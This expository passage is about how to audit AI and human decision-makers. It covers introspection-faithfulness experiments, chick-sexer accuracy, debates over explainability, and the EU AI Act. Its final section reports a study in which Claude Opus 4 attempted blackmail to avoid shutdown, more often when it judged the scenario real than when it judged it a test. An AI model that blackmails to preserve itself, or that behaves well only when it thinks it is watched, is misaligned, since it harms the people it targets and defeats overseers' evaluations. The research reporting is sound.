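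They did this once while the model was choosing and once while it was reporting, so each model had two lists of scores. They compared the lists by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the scores are in the same proportions and 0 if the lists have nothing in common. Suppose an adapter has three parts, with scores of 4, 1 and 0 for choosing. If the scores for reporting are 3, 2 and 0, then

similarity = (4×3 + 1×2 + 0×0) ÷ (√17 × √13) = 0.94

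where 17 and 13 are the sums of the squared scores in each list. If the scores for reporting are 0, 1 and 4, the similarity is only 0.06.

The average similarity was 0.34 in the faithful models and 0.08 in the unfaithful ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.36). In the faithful models, layer 38 was the most important for both choosing and reporting. In the unfaithful models, layer 38 was the most important for reporting, but layer 49 was the most important for choosing.

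These scores are estimates, so the researchers also checked them by switching off parts of the adapter. They found the parts that mattered most for one task, kept only those, and gave the model the other task. Faithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than unfaithful ones to recover the same share of their normal effect. This test is better evidence for a shared cause than the similarity scores alone because the researchers changed the adapter.

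The method's similarity score does not depend on what the report means, so the method would still work if the model reported its weights in a code or language the auditor could not read. This is an advantage over changing a cue or predicting the model's next answer, which both require the auditor to understand the explanation first.

But the test separates groups much better than individuals. The faithful models' scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.26, against 0.10 for the unfaithful ones. If both sets of scores followed bell curves, a cut-off of 0.18 would miss about 27% of the faithful models and wrongly pass about 16% of the unfaithful ones. A low score is therefore only weak evidence that a model is unfaithful. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that some accurate models with low scores may be "correct confabulators", whose reports are true but come from a separate process.

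The difference in similarity could also come from something else that changed during training, because every faithful model was built on the later copy and every unfaithful one on the early copy. The researchers did look for a link within the early copy alone, where reports were more accurate for some characters than others. Across 100 characters, the correlation between similarity and faithfulness was .20, and the confidence interval barely excluded zero. Similarity would then explain about 4% of the variation in faithfulness, far too little for an auditor to judge which of the model's reports to believe.

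The task was also very simple. Each preference was a weighted sum of five attributes, and the question named all five. The model only had to give each one a number, so the results don't show whether it could have named an unlisted cue. As in the original experiment, the reports also described general weights, not the reasons for any particular choice.

### Whether a model explains itself better than another can

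Another option is to train a model to report on itself and use the results to test whether it has privileged access to its own computations. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained several models to explain the same target model. If the target has privileged access, a trained copy of it should explain it better than a different model with the same training.

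Two of their tests used Qwen3-8B as the target. In the first, the researchers replaced some of its activations with those from a different sentence, such as one about Rome instead of Paris, and the explainer had to predict what the target would then answer. In the second, they added a hint such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question, and the explainer had to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer and, if so, to what. The table shows how often each explainer got the whole prediction right.

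| Explainer | After replacing activations | After removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B did very badly at this, predicting that the hint had made a difference in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had arranged for it to do so in about half. Training helped a great deal, and it helped the copy of Qwen3-8B more than Llama-3.1-8B, a similar-sized model from Meta.

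The copy could have gained its advantage with the hints without observing any reasons. It may only need to work out internally how it would answer with and without the hint, then compare the two answers. Another model would more often arrive at different answers. This still counts as privileged access, but to the model's answers more than to what produced them. It would help an auditor who asked whether a particular hint mattered, but not one who hadn't thought of that hint.

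In a third test, closer to the model's internals, Li and colleagues took features from Llama-3.1-8B, fed each one directly into an explainer as if it were a word, and had the explainer describe the kind of text that activates it. A feature that responds to Tokyo, New York and Paris, for example, might stand for city names. A language model compared each description with an existing label and scored it out of 100. As an explainer, the trained copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2, and the trained Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. Reusing the label of the most similar feature from the training examples scored 58.5.

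However, two close relatives of the target did just as well as its own copy, scoring 77.0 and 77.1. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 63.9 at first, but rose to 74.1 after the researchers taught it to translate the target's activations into its own. So much of a model's advantage in explaining itself seems to come from having activations similar to the target's, which a closely related model also has.

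This may encourage an auditor, because a separately trained model could explain the same features, so she wouldn't have to rely on the model whose decision she is checking. However, self-explanation needed fewer examples. With 0.8% of the training features, the copy of Llama reached 71% of its final score for matching the labels, while Qwen reached 35% of its own final score.

The training answers came from other methods of interpreting networks, which also produce errors. Some of the existing labels predicted a feature's behaviour less accurately than the trained explainers' descriptions did. Li and colleagues recommend checking a model's explanations with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

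### Noticing an altered activation

Jack Lindsey tested self-knowledge more directly in 2025. He told Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their minds, and would do so in some trials but not others. To inject a thought, he added a pattern representing a concept to the model's activations. The model then had to say whether it detected anything. Some models reported injections with better-than-chance accuracy and rarely claimed one when nothing had been added.

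The text gave no clue about which trials contained an injection, so the models could not have guessed from their input alone. This sets the experiment apart from the studies in which a simple classifier could match a model's apparent introspection. Singh and colleagues found another example of that weakness in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. The models in that study read text that contradicted a belief they held, such as text saying that the capital of France is Rome, not Paris. They had to predict a measure of how strongly they held the belief, calculated from their activations. Classifiers that saw only two of the names involved, without the surrounding text, did at least as well as the models.

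Singh and colleagues accept that Lindsey's test avoids this problem, but they think it leaves another explanation open. Adding a pattern puts a model in an unusual state, and the model might detect that something is odd without detecting that anyone has altered its activations. In Lindsey's trials, the unusual state and the alteration always occurred together.

They separated the two by adding a third kind of trial, called "gaslight". In these trials they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. They used open models because nobody outside Anthropic can access Lindsey's Claude model. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B behaved much as Claude had in the original two kinds of trial. But the two models also often reported an injected thought in the gaslight trials when the only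 choices were an injection or nothing.

The researchers then added a third possible answer, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama still could not tell the two kinds of interference apart, and it chose "injection" far too often. Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B also largely reproduced Lindsey's result but failed when given three choices. Qwen2.5-72B hardly ever reported an injection in any condition, so it did not reproduce the result.

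The control shows that success with two choices is not enough to establish that a model has access to its own states. The results don't prove that the models lack this access, and Singh and colleagues don't claim otherwise. The Claude models might have passed the harder test, and other models might learn to.

Gurnee and colleagues, from Lindsey's own team, ran a variant of his experiment that bears on part of this objection. They had Sonnet 4.5 begin its answer by claiming that it had detected an injected thought, then checked which concept it named. When they had injected the J-lens vector for "lightning" while the model was reading the question, it named lightning. Across 100 concepts, it named the right one in most trials at the best injection strength. The model could not have identified the concept from a vague sense that something was odd.

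But when the researchers injected nothing, the model named an elephant. "Elephant" had already appeared in the J-lens while the model was reading the question. The model falsely claimed that someone had put the thought there, but the thought does seem to have been present. A model may therefore report what is in the J-space fairly well and still be wrong about how it got there. Singh and colleagues say evidence is lacking on this second point.

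How much this matters depends on what the auditor wants to know. Suppose a bank's model starts approving risky loans and reports that it keeps thinking about growth. If the report is grounded, the bank has learned something about the decisions. But it still doesn't know whether someone has tampered with the model or an applicant has slipped a persuasive paragraph into his application, and these problems need different responses.

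### Who can look inside

All the other checks work from a judge's inputs, decisions and words. A model that stored a preference twice, once for choosing and once for reporting, could pass them all as long as the two copies agreed. Examining the model's internals can reveal the second copy before the two diverge. It can also show that a report depends on the right information even when nobody can check the report itself.

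To do this, the auditor needs the model's weights and the ability to change its activations. A bank that uses a model over the internet usually has neither, and would have to trust the developer's examination or persuade the developer to let an outsider examine the model. The work on the J-space comes mostly from Anthropic's researchers studying Anthropic's models, though they have also made readings from some open models available. Even with full access, the auditor needs cases where she already knows the right answer to calibrate her test. Atkinson and colleagues had such cases only because they had trained the preferences into the model themselves.

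Researchers can record activity in a nurse's brain, but they can't replace "grey" with "limp" in her thoughts and see whether her alarm and her explanation both change. Dehaene and Naccache describe the equivalent experiment on Claude as one that "remains a dream for neuroscientists". A hospital can instead change what the nurse sees, ask her colleagues to use her explanation, and count how often she is right.

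## Judging experts by results instead of reasons

Hatcheries could audit a chick sexer without asking for his reasons or knowing what features he looked for, because they could count his mistakes. According to Biederman and Shiffrar, one hatchery in the 1960s paid its sexers one cent for each chick they sexed correctly and charged them 35 cents for each error.

### Paying by the bird

The table shows what a sexer would earn on these terms for 1,000 chicks, about an hour's work.

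| Accuracy | Pay for 1,000 chicks |
|---|---|
| 95% | −$8.00 |
| 98% | $2.80 |
| 99% | $6.40 |
| 99.4% | $7.84 |

A sexer broke even at 97.2% accuracy, or 35 birds right for every one wrong. A trainee at 95% would have owed the hatchery money. The terms also rewarded care over speed. A sexer who raised his accuracy from 98% to 99.4% by working at half the pace would have earned $3.92 an hour instead of $2.80.

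Sexers handle so many chicks that their error rates can soon be measured precisely. In 1,000 chicks, a sexer who is right 99% of the time will usually make between 4 and 16 errors, and one who is right 98% of the time between 11 and 29, so an hour's work may not be enough to tell them apart. After 8,000 chicks, the ranges no longer overlap, at 62 to 98 errors and 135 to 185.

When sexers were unsure about a bird, colleagues would examine it, and if they disagreed, someone cut it open on the spot and looked at its sex organs. Horsey reports that bird-watchers, too, generally want some objective verification of their hunches, even though identifications by jizz are reliable.

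Sexers could get around the count, however, by calling doubtful chicks male, which would "bury" possible mistakes. Presumably this worked because hatcheries got rid of the males, so nobody saw a discarded female grow into a hen. A sexer who did this often would have had a better record than he deserved, and the hatchery would have lost good layers. To catch him, a manager would have had to cut open a random sample of chicks from the male tray.

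### Where experience produces skill

Most experts leave no such record. Kahneman and Klein settled on two conditions under which an outsider should trust a professional's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, which have a stable relationship to what happens next. The expert must also have had a good chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick and unambiguous feedback, but need not be able to name them.

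Fire commanders largely meet these conditions. A burning building very probably gives some sign before it collapses, and an experienced commander has seen many fires and spent years thinking and talking about them. Stock traders do not meet them, because if public information could predict how well a share would do, other traders would already have acted on it and the price would reflect it. A trader can therefore study companies for thirty years without learning to pick shares.

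An auditor can't always tell skill from luck by looking at an expert's record. Suppose 1,000 traders each guess, every year for ten years, whether the market will rise or fall. About one of them will be right every time by luck alone. His record will look like a skilled forecaster's, and he will probably believe he is skilled.

Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under conditions that can be specified. It can still be hard to tell whether a profession meets them. Kahneman and Klein point out that nobody could be sure of the outcome when Philip Tetlock set out to study long-term political forecasts. It took 15 years to establish that the experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

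The conditions can also hold for one part of a job and fail for another. In a 1992 review, James Shanteau listed occupations in which experienced people performed well and occupations in which they performed badly. He put nurses, physicians and financial auditors on both lists. An accountant who is good at checking unpaid invoices may be much worse at spotting fraud. Weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm. A good score on one task is therefore weak evidence of skill at another, even when the same person does both.

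### Why confidence is a poor substitute

Even when an auditor has neither a record nor a good reason to go on, Kahneman and Klein advise against relying on how sure the expert feels. An intuition that comes from skill feels much the same as one that doesn't, and people cannot tell where their intuitions came from. Confidence often depends on how consistent the available information is, and poor information can be very consistent. A recruiter who hears the same rumour about a candidate from three people may feel more sure of it, even though all three heard it from the same person.

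One of Kahneman and Klein's examples is a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs ten cents. It costs five, which is easy to check, but about half of the students at leading American universities gave the wrong answer.

Some professionals seem to know their limits. Weather forecasters and engineers typically refuse to judge matters outside their field. Kahneman and Klein connect this with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. But when experts get feedback that clear, an auditor can usually get it too, so she has less need to rely on how confident they are.

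### Who has to be able to vouch for the sexer

A manager who looks only at how many chicks a sexer sorts correctly treats the sexer's verdicts as knowledge. Reliabilist philosophers would agree, because they hold that a true belief is knowledge if a dependable process produced it, whether or not the believer can defend it. Chick sexers became one of their standard examples because they appear to know things without being able to justify them.

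Robert Brandom took up the example in *Insights and Blindspots of Reliabilism* (1998). He repeats a story that sexers think they go by sight but really go by smell. Smell can't be the whole explanation, since professionals recognised the sex of many of the chicks in Biederman and Shiffrar's photographs, but Brandom's argument doesn't depend on the story. He grants that a sexer may know that a chick is male without being able to give a reason. But he argues that anyone who credits the sexer with this knowledge is treating the sexer's verdict as a good reason to believe that the chick is male. There is still a reason, but it belongs to the person who relies on the sexer. Brandom concludes that knowledge of this kind can exist only as an exception, among people who otherwise give reasons and ask for them.

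This describes the hatchery well. The sexer doesn't have to vouch for his own judgement, because the manager can do it using the pay records. But the manager then needs a reason to think the records are good evidence that the sexer will judge the next bird correctly.

Brandom also argues that reliability depends on which cases we count. Suppose someone looks at a real barn in a district where, unknown to him, most of what look like barns are only painted fronts. He is a reliable judge of barns if we count the whole country but not if we count only the district, and Brandom thinks the facts don't settle which to count. Zalabardo (2017), in *Inferentialism and knowledge*, replies that this doesn't undermine every reliabilist theory. He defends one on which knowing means tracking the truth, and he defines tracking by conditional probabilities.

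Whoever is right about knowledge, an auditor has to choose which accuracy figure to use. A chick sexer may be right about 99% of all chicks but only 60% of some rare type. A farmer buying a mixed batch needs the higher figure, while a colleague deciding whether to cut open a bird of that type needs the lower one. But the auditor can keep separate scores only if she knows the rare type exists, and she would probably learn that from the sexers.

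### The argument against a double standard

In many jobs, an audit by results would favour a formula over a person. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by Grove and colleagues of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared formulas with people. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies, the people in eight, and neither had a clear advantage in the other 65. London writes in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that health professionals routinely overestimate their own ability at such tasks and underestimate what statistical methods can do for them.

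It may seem unfair to demand explanations from a machine that makes better decisions than people do if people can't explain their decisions either. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argued along these lines in a 2018 interview with *Wired*. He said it would be a disaster if regulators insisted on explanations of how AI systems work. People hire partly on gut feeling, he said, and asking them to explain the decision forces them to make up a story. He wanted regulators to judge the systems by how they perform, using experiments to check for bias and danger.

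London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues for judging by results in medicine. He describes the traditional demand that an expert system justify its recommendations by the causes at work in its field and its principles of good practice. But doctors often can't meet that demand themselves. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and it remains uncertain why lithium steadies people's moods. London thinks that where knowledge of causes is this patchy, verifying that a method works can matter more than explaining it. The comparison is good, but it depends on the verification. Doctors could trust aspirin because they had watched it work in a great many patients, and a hospital that buys a new diagnostic model may not have that experience.

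Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) take a more moderate position in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. They think people should have a right to an explanation of automated decisions, partly because nobody can appeal against a decision without knowing its basis. But they object to rules that require disclosure of a system's inner workings, since no court requires this of a judge. They think a machine's explanation should be like a person's explanation of why she bought a house, which is a few sentences about the factor that mattered most.

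That would give a rejected applicant something to work with. If the bank says that his savings were too low, he can show that it overlooked an account, and the bank has to respond. The stated reason is useful even if it didn't cause the refusal, because the bank has committed itself to it. But people in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments got short explanations of this kind wrong. Zerilli and colleagues themselves write that "utility and truth are not the same things", and an auditor who wants to know where the model will fail needs the true explanation.

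### Replies to the argument

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill rejects the double standard argument, whose premises are that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as people, and that if they are, it is a mistake to be concerned that they should be more transparent. The second premise looks especially weak. A bank that can't find out why its loan officers refuse people has a problem, and buying an equally opaque model doesn't solve it.

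There are also reasons to hold a machine to a stricter standard than a person. A model can repeat the same prejudice in every branch of a bank, whereas one loan officer's prejudice affects the applicants she sees, and her colleagues may not share it. Greater transparency is also easier to get from a model, since an auditor with access can rerun its decisions and examine its activations. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a double standard and specify two kinds of situation that call for it.

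Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, questions whether developers must choose between accuracy and explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that an explanation added to an opaque model can't be completely faithful, because if it were, it could replace the model. She concludes that developers should build models that people can read. Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Rudin and her colleagues had a computer search for a short list of rules that would do the same job, and the list it found was about as accurate as COMPAS. It predicts a new arrest within two years only if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences.

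This model's rules show exactly what produced each prediction, so nobody has to ask for reasons. A defendant can see that being a young man counts against him, and his lawyer can argue that it shouldn't. The rules don't show why young men reoffend more often.

Older research on formulas gives Rudin some support. Kahneman and Klein describe a study in which Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from 11 personality scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a readable formula, a simple weighted sum of the scores, to each clinician's judgements. These formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because a formula always gives the same answer to the same case.

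Rudin's claim is strongest for data in meaningful columns, such as age, income and previous offences. A chest X-ray is a grid of brightness values, and nobody can write a short rule based on those values. She and others have built image models that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, but a reader still has to work out what makes the two parts alike. Fluent language models are even further from anything a person could read through. For these systems, an auditor has to rely instead on results and on the tests of explanations.

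### The right to an explanation in EU law

The European Union still requires organisations to give reasons for some decisions they make using AI. Article 86 of its AI Act applies when an organisation relies on a high-risk AI system to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If that person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they are entitled to a clear and meaningful explanation from the organisation of the system's role and the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the uses listed as high-risk in the Act's third annex, including recruitment and credit scoring.

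This is closer to what Zerilli and colleagues wanted than to an inspection of the model. The duty falls on the bank, which could presumably meet it by saying that a credit model scored the application, how much that score counted, and which factors mattered most. The article does not require a check that those factors actually determined the model's score. If a bank asked a language model why it had refused someone and passed on the answer, the applicant might be satisfied even if nothing in the answer was true.

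Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week earlier, an amending law came into force that postponed the duties on high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Those duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in the third annex. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act but covers only high-risk systems, so it is doubtful how far anyone can rely on it before then. The older General Data Protection Regulation already restricts certain fully automated decisions, but Zerilli and colleagues note that it mentions a right to have the decision explained only in a recital, which isn't binding.

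### Outcomes that nobody sees

A bank that scores its loan officers by results learns only what happens to the loans they approve. Suppose an officer approves 800 of 1,000 applications and 784 of the borrowers repay, a success rate of 98%. Her record would be the same whether 20 or 180 of the 200 people she refused would have repaid. The bank could find out by lending to a random few of the people she refuses, but it would lose money on some of them. A hospital could hardly check a nurse's alarms this way, because it would have to leave babies untreated at random.

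Other outcomes arrive too late. A mortgage may go bad after ten years, when the officer has retired or the bank has replaced the model several times. Rare failures are also hard to rule out. A model that makes a disastrous mistake once in 1,000 cases still has about a 5% chance of making none in 3,000. An auditor who wants to be 95% sure that the true rate is below one in 1,000 therefore needs about 3,000 cases in a row without such a mistake. A chick sexer sees that many birds in three hours, but a surgeon may not perform that many operations of one kind in a career.

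An expert may also cause the outcomes that seem to prove him right. Kahneman and Klein retell the case of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease. His predictions would have scored well, but asking how he examined his patients might have revealed that he was infecting them, in time to save some of them.

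### When the conditions change

An expert's track record is evidence only about the kinds of cases it includes. Even a fire commander with decades of experience may misjudge a skyscraper whose steel has unexpectedly lost its heat shielding, because he has never had the chance to learn how such a building behaves. Kahneman and Klein consider the ability to recognise an abnormal case a mark of real expertise, but a record of ordinary fires is no evidence of whether a commander can do this.

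A model can have a good record because it relies on a cue that stops working when conditions change. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) gives an example. In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. One method produced readable rules, including one that patients with asthma were at lower risk. The records did show this, because hospitals had treated pneumonia patients with asthma so intensively that fewer of them died. But if a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma would have lost the treatment that had lowered their risk.

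No test on the old records could have exposed the problem, because the cue made the predictions more accurate. The researchers found it because they could read the rules. Their most accurate model was a neural network, which had probably learned the same pattern. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it rated the first as the higher risk 86% of the time, against 77% for a simpler formula. The researchers still chose the simpler formula. They could have corrected the network for asthma, but they worried that it might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed.

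Kahneman and Klein include stable conditions among their requirements for replacing a person with an algorithm, and want people to keep monitoring its performance afterwards. They also cite evidence that operators become less vigilant once an algorithm makes the decisions. Even a vigilant operator would notice that a cue had failed only after it had led to some bad decisions. An auditor who knew the cue could have warned him earlier, but she might also have warned him about changes that turned out not to matter.

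### Models that recognise a test

Scores from a test are useful only if the judge behaves the same way outside it. A chick sexer may take more care when the manager is watching, but this can't make him much more accurate. A language model may behave quite differently if something in the text suggests that it is being tested.

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a scenario in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, and told it to consider first whether the situation was a test or real. It attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was in a test.

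The model itself determined which group each run fell into, so the groups may have differed in other ways. For instance, it may have been more inclined to call the scenario a test when it was already reluctant to act. A later model attempted no blackmail in unaltered runs of a similar scenario, so a tester who saw only those runs would have given it a perfect score. But when Gurnee and colleagues suppressed its recognition that the scenario was fake, it attempted blackmail in some runs, which suggests that recognising a test does itself affect behaviour.

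The hatchery avoided this problem because it scored the sexers' ordinary work. An operator can similarly check a random sample of a model's real decisions, with nothing marking them as part of an audit. This works for loan decisions and summaries, which a model produces by the thousand. It works less well for blackmail, because a model may rarely or never have a real opportunity for it, and a tester who invents one again has to make it convincing.
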